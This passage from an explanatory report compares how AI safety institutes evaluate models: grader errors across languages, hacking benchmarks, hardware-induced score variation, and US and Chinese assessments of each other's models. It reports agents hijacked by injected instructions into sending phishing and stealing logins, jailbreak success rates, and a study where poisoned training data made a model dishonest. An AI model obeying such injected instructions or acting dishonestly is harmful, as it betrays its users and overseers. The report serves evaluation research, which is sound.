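| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
| Hidden instructions | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Risk the agent had to notice | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The grader was too lenient on harmful requests and too strict on hidden instructions, by 15 tasks each. These errors cancelled out in the overall rate of 56%, which made the grader look perfectly accurate. They would not have cancelled with a different mix of tasks, so a grader needs separate checks for each type of task as well as each language.

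France and Korea also ran their own variations, but neither repeated Singapore's main test. France used a different model to try a simpler grading prompt, which removed the step where the grader identified the type of task. Korea ran Model A at eleven temperatures (a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are) and found no significant effect on its pass rate. But Korea relied on AI graders for these scores, so it would have missed any effect the graders could not detect.

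### The hacking tests

For the hacking strand, Britain, the EU AI Office and Australia tested two open-weight models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F. Working as agents, the models had to find a hidden string of text by, for example, breaking a code. They attempted 40 professional-level tasks from the Cybench test and 79 easier ones from InterCode. The Cybench software came from CAISI, although the United States did not take part.

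The institutes agreed on a common baseline. The temperature was 0.7, and agents had ten attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per attempt. They could run Python programs and type commands into a Linux system. The institutes then changed one setting at a time:

- the temperature, to 0.55, 0.85, 1.0 or 1.15
- the token limit, to 5 million
- the prompt, to one of two versions with extra guidance on reasoning
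- the tools, by removing either Python or the command line

#### The statistical model

Ten attempts at the same task are not independent, because an agent tends to keep failing a task that is too hard for it. Model F succeeded in 56.5% of its attempts at InterCode with the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0. If all 790 attempts were independent, the standard error would be 1.8 percentage points. If all ten attempts at each task had the same result, there would be only 79 independent results and the standard error would be 5.6 points. The actual standard error lies between these two values, since Model F had mixed results on 45 of the 79 tasks.

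The analysts dealt with this by using a hierarchical model, which gives each task its own difficulty and groups the tasks by test. In simplified form, such a model can be written as:

log(p / (1 − p)) = average + test + task + AI model + temperature + (AI model × temperature) + other settings

Here p is the probability that an attempt succeeds, and each term on the right is a number estimated from the data. Using the logarithm of the odds on the left-hand side keeps p between 0 and 1. Adding 1 to the right-hand side would raise a 50% chance of success to 73%, or a 10% chance to 23%. The term in brackets lets temperature affect the two AI models differently.

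The model also pools information across tasks. If all ten attempts at a task fail, its estimated chance of success is low but not zero, because the estimate moves part of the way towards what is typical of similar tasks. The more data there is on a task, the less its estimate moves.

#### What affected the scores

The choice of test affected scores most. With the standard prompt and a temperature of 1.0, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on InterCode but only 10.5% on Cybench, which has harder tasks. Model F's rates were 56.5% and 8.2%. Switching tests therefore changed a model's score by 48 to 57 points, while switching models on the same test changed it by 11 at most. If one institute used InterCode and another used Cybench, both could say they had measured hacking ability but report very different figures for the same model.

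Changing the prompt or removing a tool had no statistically significant effect. Agents that lost the Python tool often ran Python from the command line instead. Doubling the token limit added almost no successes, and making more than five attempts per task did little to reduce uncertainty. These findings may not apply to stronger models, which can make better use of a larger budget. The Network's later guidance cites British research in which larger budgets raised success rates on hacking tasks.

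Higher temperatures made Model E worse but hardly affected Model F. (The list of key findings in the published report reverses the two models, but the detailed results consistently point to E.) The reason may be another setting, which limited Model F to the more probable next words. Model E had no such limit, so a high temperature could make it choose improbable words more often. The common baseline had fixed the temperature but not everything that interacts with it.

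Some of the tasks were faulty. One InterCode task required a file from the internet, which the agents' environment could not reach, and both models failed it in all ten attempts. Another gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four failures in ten. A keyword search found signs of such problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts at InterCode and 13% of Model E's. Three laboratories that ran the same faulty software would get matching scores that were all too low.

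Seah and colleagues combined the hacking results by model and test, without giving separate scores for Britain, the EU and Australia. If each institute had run the full baseline, the analysts could have added a term for the institute to their equation. The size of that term would have shown how much a score depends on who runs the test. A regulator would want to know this before relying on a foreign result.

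### The Network's guidance

The members published a list of principles in February 2026, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes. They agreed that evaluations should be repeatable in principle, include estimates of uncertainty and consider different languages. They had not settled how to test a whole AI system as opposed to a bare model, or how much evaluators should disclose.

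The institutes completed their guide to automated evaluations when they met in Seoul in July. It builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft guide that the American institute had released for public comment. The two guides share three aims for test design: comparable results, conditions that resemble real use, and manageable cost.

The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science requires identical grading to keep results comparable, but lets prompts vary with the purpose of the test. Evaluators are told to keep a prompt fixed when testing how well it works, but to adapt it to the model and record each change when testing the most the model can do.

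The guide would have required the three institutes in the 2024 pilot to extract answers from the model's text in the same way, because extraction is part of grading. It would have allowed them to use different prompts on SQuAD2.0. But if the aim was to find the model's best performance, the basic British and Singaporean prompts were not good enough.

Using the same grader does not guarantee the same standard of grading. In both 2025 exercises the same AI graders worked in every language, with very different error rates. The guide therefore tells evaluators to check AI graders against human judgement on a representative sample. It also suggests a way to correct the score, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

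corrected score = AI grader's average over all answers + average of (human mark − AI mark) in the sample

For Japan's Model 1, the AI grader's marks averaged 89.75% and the human marks averaged 10 points lower, which gives a corrected score of 79.75%. Japan's reviewers had marked all 400 answers. If they had marked a random 100, the correction would have had a 95% margin of about ±6 points. An institute would need a separate human-marked sample for each language, so it would still have to hire people who speak them.

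The guide covers neither refusal testing nor agents, so it leaves out most of what the two 2025 exercises tested. The members plan to work on guidance for agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

### Who designed the tests and who ran them

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines the published record of each member's role in the three exercises. It distinguishes deciding what to test and how to score it from controlling the computers and models needed to run the test. In every exercise, the institutes that led the design also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results.

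Among the other members, Australia ran tests in both 2025 exercises, and France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran some in July. Kenya and Canada have no documented runs. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the July exercise, but Singapore ran them and scored them with its own instruments. Canada is a rich country, so money alone does not explain these differences. Adan and colleagues caution that the records do not show whether Canada and Kenya chose their roles or had no alternative.

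Adan and colleagues also point out that the AI graders did badly in the languages of members with little control over the grading. Kenya's reviewers, who knew Kiswahili, could find the graders' mistakes but did not control the instruments. No institute from India represented Telugu and Hindi, because India is not a member. Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant lead the work on at least one type of harm, including the scoring, and have direct access to the models.

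A centrally designed test makes results easier to compare because every laboratory uses the same test. Having a single laboratory run it does not help with this, because nobody learns whether another laboratory would get the same results. In a key comparison, every participant makes its own measurement.

### How close the exercises came to a key comparison

| | 2024 pilot | Languages, February 2025 | Fraud and leaks, July 2025 | Hacking, July 2025 |
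|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who ran the models | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore; Japan and Australia for one language each | Singapore; France and South Korea for variations | UK, EU, Australia |
| Runs behind the main results | Not stated | One | One | Ten attempts per task |
| Institutes' scores side by side | Yes, for two tests | No | No | No |

None of the exercises had a reference value. In the pilot, the institutes could have calculated a weighted mean for GSM8K if Singapore had given an uncertainty. A mean for SQuAD2.0 would have been harder to justify, because the three prompts measured different things. The organisers of the 2025 exercises did not publish each institute's scores, which such a calculation needs. They said that they wanted to improve their methods and that the scores were not the main point. By that standard the exercises were useful, because they exposed faults in software,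 translations and graders that a single headline score would not have revealed. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise that applied these lessons.

The exercises also provide little evidence about how Chinese, American and European evaluations would compare. Australia's institute graded the Mandarin answers and Canada's the Cantonese ones, so even the tests in Chinese don't show how a Chinese institute would grade. The United States did not take part in July 2025. Adan and colleagues count it as a participant in the February exercise, which also had a cybersecurity strand, but the report on languages does not list its institute. The exercises therefore compare American and European scores only in the pilot, where the European scores came from Britain, so no EU institute has yet had its results compared with America's in this way.

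## The same open-weight model run on different infrastructure

Institutes can compare their evaluations by testing identical copies of an open-weight model, but each has to run its copy on its own computers. A Chinese institute might use Huawei's Ascend chips, partly because of American export controls, while American and European institutes use Nvidia's. The copies would give somewhat different answers to the same questions, even with randomness switched off. On large question sets, changing the chip has usually changed the score by only a point or two. Faulty hosting and differences in agent software have changed scores much more.

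### Why the answers differ

A language model writes one token at a time. It calculates a score for every possible next token, and at a temperature of zero the software always picks the highest-scoring one. Each score comes from adding long lists of numbers, and the computer rounds as it goes, so the order of addition can change the total.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how the order in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 are added can change the total. Many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format that has no values between 1 and 1.0078125. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078125. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 then gives 1.0027, which also rounds down to 1. In the more precise 32-bit format, FP32, both orders give the same total.

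The chip's design fixes part of the order of the calculations, as Cankaya (2026) explains in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*. The software determines the rest, partly according to how many requests it is processing together (the batch size). On a shared server, the batch size depends on how busy the server is. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab considers this the main reason hosted models give varying answers (quoted in Willison, 2025). The company got 80 different outputs from 1,000 identical runs, according to Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026).

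The rounding errors are tiny, but they can change the choice between two tokens that are almost tied. Yuan and colleagues recorded a case in which a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one set-up, but gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65% on another. Each new token depends on the ones before it, so after one such change the two answers can follow quite different lines of reasoning.

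### How far scores move between chips

Yuan and colleagues tested four models with 7–8 billion parameters at a temperature of zero. They used 12 set-ups, combining two types of Nvidia chip, two or four chips, and three batch sizes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, was the worst affected. Its accuracy had a standard deviation across set-ups of 9.15 points on a maths competition with 30 problems, but only 1.04 points on a test with 500. Each problem is worth 3.3 points in the smaller test. Reasoning models also write long answers, which contain more near-ties between possible next tokens. With BF16, more than 90% of the model's answers to the 500 problems diverged at some point between set-ups, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

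A model's answers can change a great deal with little effect on its score. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) describes running a small model on two Nvidia chips with the same software and requests. The text differed in about 58% of the main test's answers, but accuracy never differed by more than one percentage point. Presumably about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong.

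*Measuring and Reducing Cross-Vendor Mismatch in Language Models* (Fuadi, Tian and colleagues, 2026) compared two chips, Nvidia's A100 and AMD's MI210. Only 16% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers were identical on both. Jais, an Arabic-centred model, gave identical answers 93.5% of the time, but its answers averaged only about 12 tokens.

Higher precision helps only if both laboratories use it. When Fuadi and colleagues switched the AMD chip to FP32 and left the Nvidia chip on BF16, the share of Llama's answers that were identical on both chips fell from 16% to 9%. For another model, OLMoE, switching both chips to FP32 raised the share from 34% to 98.4%. The extra precision can also slow a model down, as it did with Jais, which took about three times as long on the AMD chip.

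### Huawei's chips and converted weights

The weights that run on a Huawei chip may differ from those the developer published. DeepSeek trained its R1 and V3 models in an 8-bit format called FP8, which Huawei's Ascend 910C does not natively support. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes converting the weights to 8-bit integers. This is a form of quantisation, which means storing or calculating with less precise numbers to save memory or suit a chip.

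A careful conversion seems to do little harm. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) compares the converted R1 on Ascend chips with DeepSeek's own online service. Their scores were within a point of each other on 14 of 16 benchmarks, and the largest gap was 2.1 points, in the Ascend version's favour. But Huawei helped build the system being tested, the comparison leaves out which chips DeepSeek's service used, and none of the benchmarks measured safety.

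More aggressive quantisation can substantially reduce a model's performance. In *Quantitative Analysis of Performance Drop in DeepSeek Model Quantization* (2025), a 4-bit version of DeepSeek-V3 lost 1.35% of its average score and a 2-bit version lost 14.66%. The 2-bit version's score on one maths competition fell from 57.9% to 31.25%. Evaluators would learn little about the original model from a dangerous-capability test on that version.

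*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) reports that converting the same model with the same software on two types of processor produced different weights. The cause was a compiler setting that affects rounding, and changing the setting removed the difference. Institutes therefore need to check the converted file as well as the original.

Huawei's software is also less mature than Nvidia's. In *Mind the Gap*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2025) assembled 100,000 artificial models from pieces of real ones and ran them on several makers' chips. The outputs matched those of an Nvidia H200, within a small tolerance, for 99.8% of models on AMD's chip, 99.6% on Intel's and 95% on Huawei's Ascend 910B. Faulty implementations of some operations caused some of the mismatches. The study didn't compare language-model answers, so the 5% mismatch on Huawei's chip can't be read as a difference in safety-test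 scores.

For *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference*, Yu (2026) used 16 Ascend 910 chips to run an AI grader for safety tests and a model that interprets images, and had to patch Huawei's software in twelve places. One fault, in how the software split a model between chips, corrupted the output without any error message. An institute that missed such a fault could mistake a broken model for a harmless one. After the repairs, the image model matched or exceeded its reference scores on two benchmarks.

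vLLM is a popular program for running language models. In *Discussion on accuracy variance* (2026), the developers of vLLM Ascend, its version for Ascend chips, reported that DeepSeek-V3.1's score on the science test GPQA ranged from 74% to 82%. They attributed the variation to changes in batching but wanted to run the test on other chips to rule out a bug. There seems to be no published comparison of one model's safety scores on Ascend and Nvidia chips. Two institutes could make one fairly cheaply with an existing set of harmful requests.

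### What hosting companies change

Institutes often use a hosting company instead of running an open-weight model themselves. Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, checks such companies by sending them 4,000 requests and comparing the responses with those from its own service. The requests test tool calls, the structured messages that a model uses to operate other software. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* results from November 2025 show that between 72% and 100% of tool calls by one version of Kimi K2 had the correct format, depending on the host.

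Moonshot also scored how closely each host matched Moonshot's own service in deciding when to call a tool. Repeated runs of that service scored at least 82.7%, so the company treated 80% as acceptable. One host, Nebius, scored 50.6%.

Some of the differences came from repairs outside the model. Moonshot's service automatically corrects the labels of earlier tool calls before the model reads them. Moonshot advises hosts to do the same and to use software that forces the model's output into the right format. Institutes would have to agree on whether such repairs count as part of the model they are testing.

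The chat template can also differ. It marks where the instructions, the user's message and the model's answer begin and end. According to vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, Kimi K2 worked best on vLLM with newer versions of Moonshot's templates. An institute with the right weights but an old template could therefore underestimate what the model can do as an agent.

Many evaluators also add a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's message. *Why benchmarking is hard*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that one common testing program gives some models the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant" while another gives none. Epoch varied the prompt and temperature for the open-weight model gpt-oss on GPQA Diamond, a 198-question version of GPQA. Scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but repeated runs with the same settings varied about as much. A system prompt could matter more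 in a refusal test, since it can specify which requests the model should decline.

Epoch also ran five open-weight models through different hosts, four times each, and found that scores differed between hosts for all five. Some hosts cut answers short or allowed fewer tokens than they advertised. The largest gpt-oss model needed more than 32,000 tokens to take the test properly, which several hosts did not allow. With another host, the setting for how much the model should reason never reached the model, so it performed the same at all three levels.

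Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which made unreliable hosts look worse than they would in its published rankings. Even so, it considers the choice of host the largest source of variation in results for open-weight models. Hosts were noticeably worse at running new models, which safety institutes most need to test.

### Agent software and computing budget

An agent needs software that gives it instructions and tools and decides what happens when a step fails. Epoch AI reports that changing this software moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. TinyFish's *What a benchmark score actually contains* reports that Claude Opus 4 scored 57.6% with one program and 64.9% with another on GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point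 difference on another agent test between using its own interface to the model and using a standard one.

Epoch recommends using the same simple agent software to compare models, and the best available product to find out how much a model can do. In the second case, the score also depends on which product the evaluators choose.

An agent's score also depends on the resources of the machine it runs on. gu-log's *Anthropic Exposes AI Benchmarks' Dirty Secret* (2026) describes an Anthropic study of this effect. If a task's memory limit equals its guaranteed memory, a brief spike in use can end the task. Anthropic suggested setting the limit at about three times the guaranteed amount, and being sceptical of score gaps below three points unless the set-ups match. The token budget can also affect scores, although doubling it made little difference in the Network's hacking tests.

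Evaluators sometimes run only part of a test. Because of infrastructure problems, OpenAI ran only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks for two of its models. If a model solved 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4%. Anthropic used 489 tasks for one model. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that in later releases Anthropic used the full set and changed the agent's tools, its use of reasoning and the number of trials.

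### Random scatter and laboratory bias

Repeating a test reduces some of these differences but not others. A laboratory's average score over R runs has three parts:

average score = value under the agreed procedure + laboratory bias + random scatter

If single runs have a standard deviation of s, the average of R runs has a standard deviation of s/√R. Increasing R does not change the bias.

Suppose the standard deviation between runs, s, is 3 points, and a host's token limit lowers every run's score by 5 points. With one run, the 95% margin is about ±6 points, so the loss could be mistaken for random variation. With 16 runs, the margin shrinks to ±1.5 points but the average is still 5 points too low, which makes the wrong result look more trustworthy.

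Different settings seem to have affected Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on GPQA Diamond. Anthropic reported 65%, while Epoch AI got an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points. Epoch suspected different settings, but evaluators often do not publish their prompts and temperatures, so it could not identify the cause, and more runs would not have helped it do so.

Rounding errors can vary randomly between runs or bias every run in the same way. Yuan and colleagues also tested models at a temperature of 0.7, where the output varies from run to run. For the small DeepSeek model on the 30-problem competition, the standard deviation between set-ups was 1.7 points when they averaged 16 runs and 0.4 when they averaged 64. At a temperature of zero, Cankaya got identical numbers every time by fixing the chip model, software, precision and batch size, except in a few programs with truly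 random ordering. A laboratory that controls its set-up this tightly will repeat the same rounding errors in every run, so averaging won't reduce them. Yuan and colleagues therefore recommend many runs at a higher temperature, or FP32 for a single run at zero.

To find the bias, institutes have to exchange parts of their set-ups or run the same reference model. If every model scored 5 points lower at a Chinese institute than at a French one, the two institutes could look for a cause common to all the results. If the gap changed from model to model, applying the same correction to every score would not work.

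### What a protocol can fix

The institutes should make sure they start with the same files by comparing hashes of the original weights, any converted weights and the chat template. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code.

A container packages the testing software with the exact versions of the other programs it needs. This works well between laboratories with similar chips, but Ascend chips need Huawei's own software. The Chinese and American containers could not be identical, so each institute would have to record what it ran. vLLM's *Qwen/Qwen3-8B-Base*, a record of a test on Ascend hardware, lists the software versions, the type of machine and the full command.

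Special software can also stop the batch size from affecting answers. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines Lab got identical outputs in 1,000 runs this way, with an overhead of about 61.5%, which other developers later cut to about 34%. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a version with negligible overhead for generating text. But answers can still differ between chips. The small model whose answers changed 58% of the time between two Nvidia chips was already running on such software.

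A laboratory can check another's calculations without owning the same chip if it has enough information. Cankaya wrote a program that reproduces the rounding of several Nvidia chips on an ordinary processor, with agreements between rival countries in mind. An inspector could use it to confirm that a recorded answer came from the declared model and set-up. Using it on results from Huawei's Ascend chips would first require working out how those chips round.

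For comparisons between different chips, reference outputs are more practical. Each institute would first run a set of ordinary questions with known results and fix its set-up if the score fell outside an agreed range. Moonshot AI does this for hosts of its models, with tests that target particular faults. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* includes a maths test with long answers, because short ones can hide memory bugs and damage from quantisation. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two servers with eight Nvidia chips each. An institute could pass these checks and still get the wrong refusal rate, so a safety comparison would also need reference requests about harmful topics.

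None of this works fully for a model that institutes can reach only through its developer's servers, because the developer may change the model without renaming it. LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* warns that, for this reason, a score from May might not be reproducible in July. Institutes could repeat the reference requests before and after a test, which would reveal a large change but might miss a new filter on a topic the requests don't cover. They could also test on the same day, but a third institute checking their results a month later might be testing a different model.

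## How US and Chinese institutes have tested each other's models

American and Chinese evaluators can test each other's open-weight models without cooperating. CAISI has published at least five evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, a member of CnAISDA, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation outside CnAISDA, have both tested American models alongside Chinese ones. In their recent reports, the two sides have mostly used different tests on different versions of the models, which makes their results hard to compare.

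### CAISI's evaluations in 2025

President Trump's AI Action Plan told CAISI to publish evaluations of advanced Chinese models, and the first came out on 30 September 2025. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some of the benchmarks were public, and others were private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

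#### Capability and cost

The best American model beat V3.1, the best of the DeepSeek models, on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in hacking and software engineering, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks. In December CAISI published a table that also included Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking. These are five of the table's eight tests, with the percentage of tasks each model solved.

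| Test | GPT-5 | Opus 4 | gpt-oss | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | 73.5 | 46.9 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| CVE-Bench (hacking) | 65.6 | 66.7 | 42.2 | 36.7 | 50.5 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 63.0 | 66.7 | 42.6 | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 | 78.8 | 71.2 | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | 91.9 | 66.7 | 72.9 | 77.6 | 84.3 |

How far behind DeepSeek looks depends on which American model it is compared with. GPT-5 beat DeepSeek's V3.1 on all eight tests. But V3.1 beat gpt-oss, the only American open-weight model in the group, on six of the eight and lost only on hacking. The comparison with GPT-5 makes sense for a government that wants to know which country is ahead, but a company that wants to run a model on its own servers would care more about the comparison with gpt-oss.

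CAISI compared costs using a smaller American model, GPT-5 mini, which cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI described the results as preliminary and said it was not endorsing any model, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI report finds American AI dominates, DeepSeek lags*.

#### Hijacking and malicious requests

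CAISI also tested whether an attacker could hijack an AI agent with instructions meant to divert it from the user's task. Agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents running on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details. The ratio alone does not show how often agents were hijacked, since it could mean 60% against 5% or 6% against 0.5%.

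When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. That gap is too wide to result from chance or a slightly different grader, but it could depend on the technique, because a developer may have trained its model to resist one well-known jailbreak and not others.

#### Political narratives

The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. iHLS, a technology news site, reports that the test used 190 questions. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking's answers agreed with an average of about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, and with very few in Spanish and Arabic.

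Within eleven weeks of the DeepSeek report, CAISI had added questions and narratives to the test, and it warned that the new scores were not directly comparable with those in that report. To allow a comparison, it showed scores for R1 and R1-0528 on the new version next to Kimi's.

It is debatable whether a test for misleading political narratives belongs in a safety evaluation. Repeating a government's account of history does not help anyone build a weapon, and the score depends on who lists the narratives and decides which are misleading. Chinese assessors, whose compulsory tests focus on political content, might mark the same answers as safe. But CAISI's instructions include looking for "malign foreign influence", and a newspaper or school choosing a model would want to know if it repeats such narratives. CAISI reported the political score separately from capability, so readers who object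 to it can ignore it. Its 2026 reports on DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have no political test.

### How CAISI's method changed in 2026

#### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks (CAISI, 2026). It had committed to them in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which the Chinese model did badly. Two used tasks that developers were unlikely to have trained on. One was PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language.

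CAISI combined the scores with item response theory, a method from school testing that estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. The probability that model i solves task j is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

where θᵢ is the model's ability and δⱼ is the task's difficulty. CAISI fitted this to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and converted the abilities to a scale on which 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1260, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and V4 Pro scored 800. The 460 points between GPT-5.5 and V4 Pro multiply the odds by about 14, so V4 Pro should solve about 7% of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves half the time. CAISI concluded that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5, released eight months earlier.

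This method links tests so that two models can get scores on the same scale without taking the same ones, as long as enough other models have taken overlapping sets of tests. But the formula assumes that a single ability explains success on every task. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three maths tests and one science test, but it solved 32% of CAISI's hacking challenges, compared with 46% for Opus 4.6, and scored 44% on PortBench, compared with 60%. Its overall position therefore depends on how much each subject counts, and CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight.

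DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then only two months old. The published detail suggests that CAISI's results differed mainly because the two sides chose different tests. CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond, so a badly configured copy of the model is an unlikely explanation. It is less clear why V4 Pro did worse on CAISI's tests. DeepSeek may have trained it on material similar to the public questions, or the model may be weaker at the long agent tasks that CAISI included. CAISI also estimated the hacking score from a subset of the challenges, using the same statistical model.

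The cost result reversed. V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, and across all seven it ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. This time CAISI published its rule for choosing the American model. It excluded any model that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token than V4 Pro, which left only GPT-5.4 mini.

#### GLM-5.2

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) gives much more detail about how the institute ran its tests. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and CAISI judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. It was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and as good at hacking as Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

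CAISI took some care to get good results from the model. It ran the weights in the 8-bit format that Z.ai seems to use and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. It also used Z.ai's recommended prompt for the maths tests, because scores were 5–10% lower without it.

It had become harder to pass the hijacking test by preparing for one known attack. CAISI tried 31 public attacks, used a separate set of tasks to choose the most effective one for each model, and then measured how often it worked. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2. An automated system then searched for new attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these than the other open-weight models did, but fewer than the closed American models. The 2025 result for DeepSeek is therefore a poor guide to Chinese models in general.

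GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused in ten tasks that asked it, as an agent, to develop working attacks on a browser component without stating a malicious purpose. An institute that ran only one of these tests would badly misjudge the model's safeguards. GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models. CAISI graded how much relevant detail the answers contained because a model can respond to a jailbreak without providing anything useful. Jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed.

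#### Downloaded weights and hosted services

To compare safeguards, CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters switched on, but tested GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6 as bare weights on its own servers. It explained that a company hosting the weights itself would use them this way. It warned that tests of the Chinese developers' own services might give different results, especially on safeguards.

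This comparison is fair for a company that plans to download the model, but unfair to a Chinese developer if readers take it to describe the developer's own website, which may also have filters. Anzen Research, a little-known auditing group, found that the provider's filter, the model's visible reasoning and the framing of the scenario could each change safety estimates for Kimi K3 several-fold. The group considers it misleading to give a single headline number for such a model. CAISI could address the objection by testing both the weights and the service.

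For the capability tests, CAISI used versions of the American models with the developers' filters switched off, because refusals would hide what a model can do. CAISI presumably needed the developers' help to do this. A Chinese institute would probably not get the same access, so it would tend to underestimate the American models on tasks that their filters block.

#### Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, before the company had released the model's weights. Because of how K3 was hosted, they ran only a few hacking tests. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of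 76.2% for leading American models, which the institutes did not name.

In a simulated attack on a company's network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real network would be harder to attack.

The institutes published only combined results, so they don't show whether Britain and the United States would have got the same scores separately. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment, but 21.4% in the report that NIST had released six days earlier. The earlier score had a standard error of 0.9 points. If the later one had the same error, the gap is about twice the standard error of the difference, which is borderline for a chance result. The institutes may have used different runs or settings,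 but neither report discusses the gap.

By December, Britain's AISI had found that Kimi K3.1 Pro, K3's successor, performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on three new simulated networks. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as the first open-weight model to reach this level. Moonshot AI released it in October, four months after Mythos 5 came out.

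### The Shanghai AI Laboratory's reports

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication, and collusion between AI agents. The laboratory set two thresholds. A model that crosses a "yellow line" needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release, and one that crosses a "red line" should not be developed further or deployed. None of the models it tested crossed a red line. CAISI's reports compare each model with others, usually by how many months it is behind, and have no such thresholds.

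*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas, leaving out biological and chemical risks and collusion. It lists 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. Its range of topics is much wider than CAISI's. In one experiment, for example, contaminating 1–5% of a model's training data was enough to make the model dishonest in unrelated areas.

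The hacking test, PACEbench, has 32 tasks. In 17 of them the agent attacks a single vulnerable server. Seven involve several servers, most with some secure ones mixed in, and in five the agent has to break into one server to reach the next. The last three put a firewall in front of the target. The agents had five attempts at each task and passed if any attempt succeeded. The total is a weighted sum of the scores on the four groups, in the same order:

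total = 0.2A + 0.3B + 0.3C + 0.2D

The table gives the results for seven of the ten models that took the test.

| Model | One server (A) | Several servers (B) | Chained (C) | Firewall (D) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.590 | 0.370 | 0.133 | 0.333 | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.410 | 0.370 | 0.067 | 0.333 | 0.280 |
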